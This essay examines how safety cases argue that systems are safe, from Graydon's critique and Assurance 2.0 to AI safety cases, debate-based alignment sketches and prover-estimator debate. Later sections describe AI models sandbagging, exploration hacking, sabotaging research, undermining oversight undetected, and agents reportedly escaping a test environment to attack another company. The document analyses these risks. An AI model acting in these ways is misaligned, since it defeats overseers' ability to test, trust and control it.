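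The main difference from formalizing mathematics is that nearly every fact about the world enters a formal safety argument as an axiom, so a false one does not stand out. In mathematics, someone who formalizes the false proof that √4 is irrational has to prove that if 4 divides n², then 4 divides n, and cannot. Adding that step as an axiom would be conspicuous, because Lean proofs normally use only three axioms.

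### How doubts add up

A valid argument guarantees a true conclusion only if all its premises are true. Suppose it has ten premises, each with a 95 percent probability of being true. The probability that at least one is false is at most 10 × 5 = 50 percent, so the probability that all are true, and therefore that the conclusion is true, is at least 50 percent.

The worst case occurs when no two premises are ever false together. If the premises are independent, they are all true with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. If they all fail together, for example because they all rest on the same faulty instrument, the figure is 95 percent. The guarantee shrinks quickly as the argument grows:

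| Premises, each 95 percent probable | Guaranteed probability of the conclusion | Guarantee if the premises are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 75% | 77% |
| 10 | 50% | 60% |
| 20 | 0% | 36% |

To guarantee 95 percent confidence in the conclusion of an argument with ten premises, the author would have to reduce the average doubt about each premise to 0.5 percent. With a hundred premises, the average doubt could be no more than 0.05 percent.

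These figures are lower limits, since a system can be safe even if a premise in its safety case is false. They also ignore that two pieces of evidence may separately support the same claim. Bloomfield and Rushby used to calculate confidence with these two formulas, but in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) they no longer recommend them for general use. The result drops with every layer of the argument and hardly depends on how the argument works.

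### Graydon's search for evidence

Graydon also surveyed proposals to formalize arguments about safety, security or similar properties. He searched four digital libraries and read the twenty papers that met his criteria. Six claimed or implied that a mechanical check would justify more confidence in an argument's conclusion, but none of the six offered substantial evidence for this.

Only one paper tried to show that safety cases contain the sort of error a machine could find, and it relied on the review by Greenwell and colleagues. Graydon re-examined the 45 fallacies in that review and concluded that none was strictly formal, meaning that none would still be visible if every term were replaced with a meaningless symbol. The most common problem, with 16 instances, was a reason that did not support its claim. An author could make the same mistake in formal logic by adding the rule "if the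 code has been reviewed and has passed its unit tests, it meets its deadlines".

Greenwell and colleagues deliberately left formal fallacies out of their list, so their counts are weak evidence about how common such errors are.

Ambiguous words can also survive translation into symbols. In Graydon's example, the premises are that the Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers. A program correctly deduces that the Desert Bank is next to a river. But "bank" means a business in one premise and a strip of land in the other, which a person would notice at once. He also warns against sending reviewers only the informal premises. They might accept a figure for how long a program takes to run because they can't see that the argument uses it for a program that other tasks can interrupt.

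Managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors may not be able to read formal notation, although they have to use the safety case when they change or operate the system. If the notation causes them to make more mistakes than the checker prevents, the system becomes less safe.

Graydon proposed experiments that could settle the matter, but did not run them. In one, volunteers would read either a formal or an informal version of the same argument, and researchers would compare their speed and comprehension. In another, one group would look only for informal fallacies, and a second group would look for both informal and formal ones. The researchers could measure how much time a mechanical check would save and how many formal fallacies people miss. At that time, nobody knew how good human reviewers were at finding formal fallacies.

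His survey therefore shows that the benefits were untested, not that there are none. He worked alone and looked at only the first sixty results of very large searches, so he may have missed relevant papers. He credited only Rushby with saying openly that the benefit was a hypothesis. Rushby's reason for the hypothesis was that theorem provers had found subtle flaws in his own verification proofs.

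### Counterexamples to calculated confidence

Other researchers keep the argument informal but calculate how much confidence its conclusion deserves. Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve such methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. For nine of them, they found a case in which the method gives an implausible answer. The other three methods came without a worked example that Graydon and Holloway could adapt.

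One method combines scores for how strongly the evidence supports or undermines each claim. Graydon and Holloway applied it to a system with 21 hazards. With good evidence about all of them, the claim that every hazard was under control scored 0.80. They then changed the evidence about one hazard so that it counted heavily against the claim, and the score fell only to 0.77. When they next relabeled 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, the score dropped to 0.08.

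In another method, the conclusion depended partly on whether the list of hazards was complete. Lowering confidence in the list's completeness from 99.9 percent to 0.1 percent reduced confidence in safety only from 90 to 86 percent. A third method assessed the list partly by whether there was information about the competence of the people who made it, so two engineers with a well-documented history of incompetence would get full marks.

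The evidence for these methods was thin. The developers of one asked 31 master's students to judge short arguments on a five-point scale. The students' answers differed from the method's by roughly 0.7 to 1.1 points, about as much as their own answers changed when they judged the same argument again. But the developers had used the same experiment to set the method's parameters. The evidence for another method was expert opinion, which does not measure accuracy. After its developers gave a presentation to 21 safety experts, 13 agreed that the method would make assessments of evidence more accurate, and the other eight neither agreed nor disagreed.

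Graydon and Holloway objected to using these methods to decide whether a dangerous system may operate, because people can trust an exact-looking number more than its inputs justify. They did not claim that probability theory was at fault.

### Assurance 2.0 and the search for defeaters

Robin Bloomfield and Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, an approach to safety cases and similar arguments about security and other properties. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), they judge a case by its logic, how well it survives challenges, the risks that remain and, last, probabilities. Each step should be deductive if possible, and where it cannot be, the case's author has to acknowledge the gap.

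The challenges are called defeaters. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, recommend recording defeaters in the safety case along with the answers to them, so that later readers can see which doubts somebody has already considered. A defeater about a piece of software might go as follows:

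1. The author claims that the software contains no unreachable code, such as old debugging instructions that should never run but that a fault might activate. The evidence is that the tests ran every part of the program.
2. A reviewer objects that the testers measured this on the source code. The compiler may have added instructions that do not appear there.
3. The testers measure again on the compiled program. If the tests ran every part of it, they have defeated the defeater. If not, the claim has to wait until someone explains or removes the rest.

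A safety case may leave a doubt unresolved if its authors can show that the risk is negligible. They must also consider such doubts together, because ten minor warnings from an analysis tool may be acceptable even if a hundred would not be.

This procedure resembles the exchange between a referee and a proof's author, and it addresses Leveson's complaint that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. However, it is hard to know when to stop. Rushby's *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* requires that reviewers be unable to imagine any new information that would change their minds. Whether a case meets this requirement depends on who the reviewers are. People who assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" might not have imagined any such information, whereas the engineers who maintained it knew about the ruptured duct. It would also take an experiment to learn whether reviewers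 find more flaws when they have to record defeaters.

### Can the numbers be rescued?

Bloomfield and Rushby reply to Graydon and Holloway that nobody should calculate confidence in an argument that has failed on logical grounds. Reviewers would not accept a claim about a hazard if most of the evidence were against it, so nobody would calculate confidence in the case with 21 hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby also multiply confidence in the other claims by confidence that a step's conditions hold, for example that the hazard list is complete. If confidence in the other claims is 90 percent, the result is 76.5 percent when confidence in the list is 85 percent, and close to zero when the list is almost certainly incomplete.

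This deals with the extreme cases, but reviewers still have to decide how probable a claim must be before they treat it as true. One reviewer might accept a claim that is 70 percent probable while another rejects it.

In place of the two older formulas, Bloomfield and Rushby choose a calculation that fits the way the subclaims support the main claim. They illustrate several with three subclaims in which the reviewer has 90, 85 and 80 percent confidence:

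| Relation between the subclaims | Calculation | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and nothing is known about how they are related | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | product of the confidences | 61% |
| Each covers an equal share of the risk | average | 85% |
| One covers everything that the others cover | highest confidence | 90% |
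| Each supports the whole claim, and the doubts are independent | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

The same three judgments can therefore give anything from 55 to 99.7 percent. The choice of calculation matters more than the evidence scores, and a person has to make and defend that choice.

If the main claim is that the system controls every hazard, that claim cannot be more probable than the weakest subclaim, which here has a probability of 80 percent. The average of 85 percent makes sense as the probability that the system will cope with whichever hazard arises. A safety case should state which of the two claims it makes.

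Graydon and Holloway also objected that splitting a claim can change the average. The average of 95 and 50 percent is 72.5 percent, but if the author splits the stronger claim into ten parts, each still at 95 percent, the average rises to 90.9 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived, because real arguments divide naturally and confidence in the smaller parts would change. A better answer is that their method allows unequal weights. If the ten parts share the weight of the original claim, the result stays at 72.5 percent, although someone then has to justify the weights.

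Adding evidence can also lower the calculated confidence. In one example, testing gives 95 percent confidence and an automatic analysis of the code gives 90 percent. If the two are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply by 90 percent because the reviewer is not sure that they are independent, which leaves just under 90 percent. This is lower than the 95 percent from testing alone, even though doubt about independence is no reason to trust the tests less.

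Numbers may be more useful for showing what a piece of evidence contributes. In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, a correct program passes its tests 98.5 percent of the time and an incorrect one passes 33 percent of the time. The example assumes that most such programs are correct, so the probability that a program is correct is already 98.5 percent before the tests. A pass raises it to 99.5 percent, which only triples the odds. If the specification is required to be easy to test, an incorrect program passes 13 percent of the time, so a pass is stronger evidence that the program is correct. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that they invented these inputs, and they value the comparison more than the figures.

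Practitioners remain doubtful. Bloomfield and Rushby report that in several studies of how people assess safety cases, few participants were very enthusiastic about quantitative methods.

### Heuristic arguments

Defeaters matter in a safety case because a new fact can overturn its conclusion, whereas a conclusion that follows deductively still follows when premises are added. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI systems safe, has tried to develop a formal account of reasoning that stays open to revision in this way. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, calls such reasoning a heuristic argument, which gives explicit reasons for an estimate without proving it.

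Their starting point is a default rule, which treats two quantities as independent until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. Number theorists have long reasoned like this about twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. To estimate how many pairs there are below a million:

1. A number near x is prime with a probability of about 1/ln x. If x and x + 2 were independent, both would be prime with probability 1/(ln x)². Adding this up gives about 6,247 pairs.
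2. They are not independent, because if x is odd, so is x + 2. Correcting for this doubles the estimate to 12,494.
3. Division by 3 matters too. If x and x + 2 were independent, neither would be a multiple of 3 in 4/9 of cases. In fact this happens in only 1/3 of cases, when x leaves a remainder of 2. Multiplying by 3/4 gives about 9,370.
4. Similar corrections for 5, 7 and all larger primes bring the estimate down to about 8,248.

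The true number is 8,169. A reader can check every step, and anyone who notices another connection between x and x + 2 can add it. But the argument does not prove that even one pair exists.

The correction in the second step was right, but it moved the estimate from 24 percent too low to 53 percent too high. Someone who wanted a high number could stop there without saying anything false. Christiano and his co-authors wanted a general procedure that estimates a quantity from a set of arguments without being misled by spurious ones. In 2022 they listed properties that such a procedure should have, but they knew of no procedure that had them all.

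ARC is interested in neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems. Tests can miss rare failures, and proving how a large network will behave on every input looks extremely hard. Researchers might be able to estimate how often a network would fail by using a heuristic argument based on its internal structure.

For safety cases, the default would be controversial. Suppose an aircraft has two speed sensors, and each fails on one flight in a thousand. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail on one flight in a million. If ice disables both at once, both could fail on one flight in a thousand. Under ARC's rule, the designer gets credit for the backup sensor until someone identifies a shared cause of failure such as ice. A regulator has good reason to reverse this default and give no credit until the designer has shown that the sensors fail independently.

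## How explicit are the safety cases written for AI systems?

The seL4 team could prove its code correct because they had a written specification of what the code should do. Nobody has such a specification for a large AI model, because its developers train it instead of programming each behavior. Arguments that a model is safe therefore rely mainly on tests and on how the company trains and monitors it.

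### From first proposals to company practice

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguished four arguments a developer could make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy although it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Later that year, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) noted that a safety case for a general-purpose model will often have to cover many users with open-ended purposes. A carmaker, by contrast, can limit its case to a family car on British roads.

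The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has since helped to write templates and sketches, which are safety cases with partly hypothetical evidence. One template is for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks because it fails tests of the necessary skills. This argument assumes that the tests cover those skills and that the model performed as well as it could. *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024), which Apollo Research wrote with AISI and others, is about models that hide their abilities, for which the second assumption would be false.

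In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to a cyber inability argument. They found it hard to express their confidence as a number, although trying to do so could improve the safety case. To estimate the probability of individual claims, they adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see one another's answers and revise their own. They replaced the experts with language models. This makes the estimate easier to reproduce, but it may still be wrong if the models share a mistaken assumption.

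*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes researchers in this field for mostly justifying a system after its developers have built it. In other industries, engineers are supposed to use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. Leveson made a similar complaint about safety cases in general.

OpenAI has since proposed safety cases for an earlier stage, training. In July 2026 its agents escaped a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), published that September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to anticipate. By November,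 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

Both documents describe a procedure, whereas Anthropic's risk reports contain the arguments themselves. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that Claude Opus 4's own misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe.

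### One published argument, step by step

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, covers models up to Claude Opus 4.6. One section is about the danger that a model could automate research and development, for example in AI or on weapons. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined this section in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The argument runs roughly as follows:

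1. Anthropic surveyed 16 of its staff. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. According to the report, none of them believed that the model met the threshold.
2. Opus 4.6 is therefore not at, or very close to, the point of fully automating AI research.
3. AI research is the field Anthropic understands best, and the company uses it as an early proxy for other fields.
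4. The risk that Opus 4.6 causes a catastrophe by automating research in any field is therefore very low.

The reader has to supply at least five further steps:

- **The answers imply a low probability.** The lowest answer on the form was "Unlikely", defined as less than a 50 percent chance. An employee who thought the chance was 40 percent would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was 0.1 percent.
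- **The staff can judge this accurately.** METR has run trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, and they left it skeptical of people's estimates. It also thought the survey's wording might encourage low answers.
- **The follow-up did not distort the results.** Five of the 16 first gave a different answer, and Anthropic then contacted those five. One of them never directly answered the question, so only 15 had put the chance below 50 percent.
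- **AI research would become automated before other dangerous fields.** METR thinks this is likely but wants an explicit argument for it.
- **A model that cannot fully automate research cannot speed it up dangerously.** METR disagrees. A model might run and analyze every experiment while people still chose the direction of research, and progress could still become much faster.

METR agreed with the second and fourth steps but was "uncertain" whether the second was enough to show that the risk was low. It accepted the conclusion instead because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 lacked the necessary abilities, and because after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. Based on the original report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. The argument is like the flawed proof that √12 is irrational, in which the conclusion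 is true but the stated reasons do not establish it. The evidence from public use also could not have justified releasing the model, because it became available only after the release.

Anthropic made more of its premises explicit in its August 2026 report. The section on misalignment lists eight ways in which a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, and argues separately that the list is sufficient. Another numbered claim is that the models are unlikely to be able to undermine Anthropic's oversight without leaving signs. Several later claims depend on this one because they treat the absence of observed misbehavior as evidence that misbehavior is rare. Critics can now challenge the premise directly, but it is still hard to test, since a model that could hide its misbehavior would leave the same record as one that had nothing to hide. Axios' *Anthropic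 sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its overall estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

### A safety case based on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at AISI, 2025) outlines a safety case for a future AI agent that does AI research slightly better than people can. The case is meant to show that the agent would not sabotage the research, for example by faking results that its users could not check.

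The agent works in an offline data center. Developers send it a question, it works for a fixed period such as 12 hours, and it returns something like a research paper. They then reset the data center. To make the agent honest, they train it through debates in which one AI system defends an answer and another looks for flaws. A model of human judgment decides the final point in dispute, and the debaters receive rewards accordingly. The safety case makes four main claims:

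1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, a state in which neither could earn much more by changing its strategy.
2. At that equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The fraction stays small during use, because the developers continue to train the agent on its new work.
4. An agent that makes mistakes this rarely cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

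The largest gap is in the first claim. A model might avoid trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces it. This behavior, called exploration hacking, could make training appear to have finished when better strategies remain. Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to detect it but do not know how to rule it out. They say it is "mostly a hunch" that exploration hacking is the main way the first claim could fail, and they leave the box for that evidence blank.

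The argument for the second claim compares a real debate, which follows only one branch, with an imagined debate in which the debaters pursue every argument and counterargument and judges assess every branch. The developer must show that the real debate gives nearly the same answers as the imagined one, and that those answers are nearly always true. However, judges may share a bias, and a researcher's sense of which experiment is promising may be hard to defend in explicit steps. A debater might also use a word in different senses in different branches, as in Graydon's example of the Desert Bank, and judges who see only the end of one branch would not notice. A second blank box is for evidence that small errors in the subclaims would not change the final answer.

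The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions successful sabotage would take. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, one action in 1,000 is bad on average, and sabotage requires ten bad actions in one run. If the bad actions occur independently, the chance of ten or more in a run is about one in nine million. But an agent with the same average could behave perfectly in nine runs and take ten bad actions in the tenth, so one run in ten would contain enough bad actions for sabotage. The average error rate alone therefore does not justify the one-in-nine-million figure. Buhl and colleagues recognize that errors might be coordinated, and they rely partly on continued training and extra checks of the finished paper.

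They conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". Their blank boxes are like the `sorry` placeholders in a Lean exercise, except that nobody knows whether the missing evidence can be found.

### Obfuscated arguments

A debate can fail even when both debaters know that an argument is wrong. Beth Barnes described this problem in 2020 after it arose in experiments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains it with prime numbers.

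Suppose Alice wants to convince a judge that x is prime, although it is the product of two primes. If x is not prime, it has a factor between 2 and √x. Alice divides that range into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Only one of these ten claims is false. For x = 8,633, which is 89 × 97, Bob can easily find the false one. But if the two primes have 300 digits each, no known method would let an ordinary computer find them in a reasonable time.

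Bob can still know that x is not prime, because the test with randomly chosen numbers shows this without finding a factor. Alice can run the test too, so both know that one of her claims is false, but neither knows which. Under the older rules, Bob has to choose a claim to dispute. Alice then divides the interval in that claim into ten smaller ones, and Bob chooses again. If he guesses each time, his chance of picking the false claim in each of five rounds is one in 100,000.

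This argument passes Easwaran's convertibility test, because anyone who had a factor of x could immediately point to the false claim. But Bob can know the conclusion is false without having a factor. Voevodsky was in a similar position after Simpson announced his counterexample, although nobody had designed that proof to hide its error. Someone reviewing a safety case with hundreds of subclaims could be too. They might find each subclaim 99 percent probable and have good reason to think that at least one is false, but be unable to say which.

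### What prover-estimator debate proves

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. Alice chooses one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach a question that a person can judge. Alice gains if she was right about the direction of Bob's errors and loses if she was wrong. Bob's reward is the opposite of hers.

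With the ten intervals, Bob can say that each subclaim has a 90 percent chance of being true and that exactly one is false, which implies that x is not prime. If Alice picks an interval and says that 90 percent is too low, she is right nine times out of ten and gains 0.1 each time. She loses 0.9 the other time. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so she does not benefit from hiding the flaw.

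The main theorem has two parts. First, an honest prover can earn at least a certain positive average reward against any estimator, provided that it can answer every subclaim correctly and that its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cause only limited doubt about the conclusion. Second, for every dishonest prover, there is an estimator with limited extra computing that keeps the prover's average reward below a limit, which depends on how often the prover's original answers are correct. The second part does not require stability, so a false argument cannot win on average just by being unstable.

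The theorem measures stability with a number ρ. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion can have at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies found effective. The majority verdict changes only if a sixth of all the studies are wrong, and ρ is 4. If each study has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the verdict has at most a 20 percent chance of being wrong, however many studies there are.

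An argument that needs all ten of its premises has ρ = 10, which gives the same 50 percent limit as the earlier calculation for ten premises at 95 percent. Ordinary proofs have this form, since one false step can invalidate the whole proof. The theorem therefore suits arguments that combine many pieces of evidence better than it suits long chains of deduction. An honest prover may be unable to win with a true argument that is too unstable.

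Bob's extra computing is modest only when Alice makes few subclaims at a time. The bound for q subclaims includes the factor 2³ᑫ, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The honest prover's guaranteed reward also shrinks as the debate gets deeper. With ρ = 4 and five levels of subclaims, it is 1/4,096, while the reward in the last round can be as large as 1, so training would have to respond to very small differences in reward.

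A second theorem shows that if the conditions hold, the prover nearly always answers correctly at equilibrium. Neither theorem shows that practical training will reach that equilibrium or that human judges are accurate. Those are separate claims in the safety case.

The proof has also needed correction, because an earlier preprint defined stability with conditional probabilities (the chance of each subclaim given the others), which made its main theorem wrong. Three of the researchers found the error and fixed it by using the probability of each subclaim on its own. Formalizing the theorem would protect against this kind of mistake, but would not show that real debates meet its conditions.

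### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a more formal approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Developers would have to provide this kind of guarantee for systems above certain levels of risk or capability.

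The main objection is that the physical world is hard to specify. As Fetzer argued about computer programs, a proof about a model applies to the world only if the model is accurate. An AI system that gives advice poses a harder problem than a microkernel, because the world model would have to predict what people do with the advice. Someone would also have to define harm mathematically.

A defender can reply that the model does not have to be exact. In the braking example, it could allow any tire grip from 0.4 to 1. The carmaker could then no longer prove that the car stops from 100 km/h within 45 meters, because at the lowest grip it needs 98 meters. But the carmaker could limit the car to 67 km/h and prove that it always stops within 45 meters under the model. This guarantee would cover wet roads, but it would still depend on the premise that grip never falls below 0.4. On ice, grip might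 be 0.1, and the car would need about 176 meters to stop even from 67 km/h.

Another reply is to start with systems whose acceptable behavior people can already specify, such as software components. This has become more practical since 2024, because AI systems can now write long formal proofs quickly. The remaining work is to write and check the specification and the world model. Neither reply removes the objection for a general-purpose assistant, because nobody knows how to write a world model that covers everything its users might do.

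### Who checks the arguments, and what can they see?

METR could examine Anthropic's argument about automated research more closely than the public could. Anthropic gave a small METR team a nonpublic document that included the survey questions, some results from internal monitoring and the company's own review of the report. METR also drew on answers to more than two dozen questions from its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), for which it had received the unredacted report. This access let METR discover that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". But METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations with staff, so it could not judge whether the conversations had influenced anyone's answer.

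Anthropic could also veto publication of the review. It did not do so and asked for no redactions, but METR wants future agreements to cover redactions only. The official review began in March, after Anthropic had published the report, and METR published its findings on 8 May. People were already using Opus 4.6 when METR asked for better evidence, whereas a journal's referee can ask an author to repair a proof before it is published.

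In the public version of its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic withheld text that it thought could help people misuse AI or would reveal commercially sensitive information. The company promised to show this text to its internal stress-testing team and some external reviewers, and to ask them whether the redactions were appropriate. The public can't see the withheld text, so it has to rely on those reviewers' judgment.

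Outside review is not automatic either. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that the current version of Anthropic's safety policy commits the company only to work toward a practice of comprehensive, public external review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but had not.

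A reviewer who reads a full safety case may still miss a false premise about what the company does in practice. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rated the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Any safety argument that relied on the filters depended on the premise that they covered all such traffic, which was false for eleven months. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself in the August report. An outsider would have needed access to Anthropic's systems to find it, just as an inspector would have needed to examine the Nimrod as well as its paperwork.

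OpenAI's September guidelines require several people inside the company to look for such problems. According to Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), someone from another team must write a dissenting report that independently assesses the risk, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders responsible for research and safety then review the case, and each can veto the training run. If someone later discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must start a plan to pause all affected runs.

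The dissenting report is a way of finding defeaters, and the veto lets one unconvinced leader stop a run. But the people who write the report and hold the veto all work for OpenAI, and may share its assumptions and its interest in finishing the model. The guidelines also require that auditors have enough access to verify the case. How much outsiders can learn from an audit will depend on who the auditors are and whether they may publish their findings.
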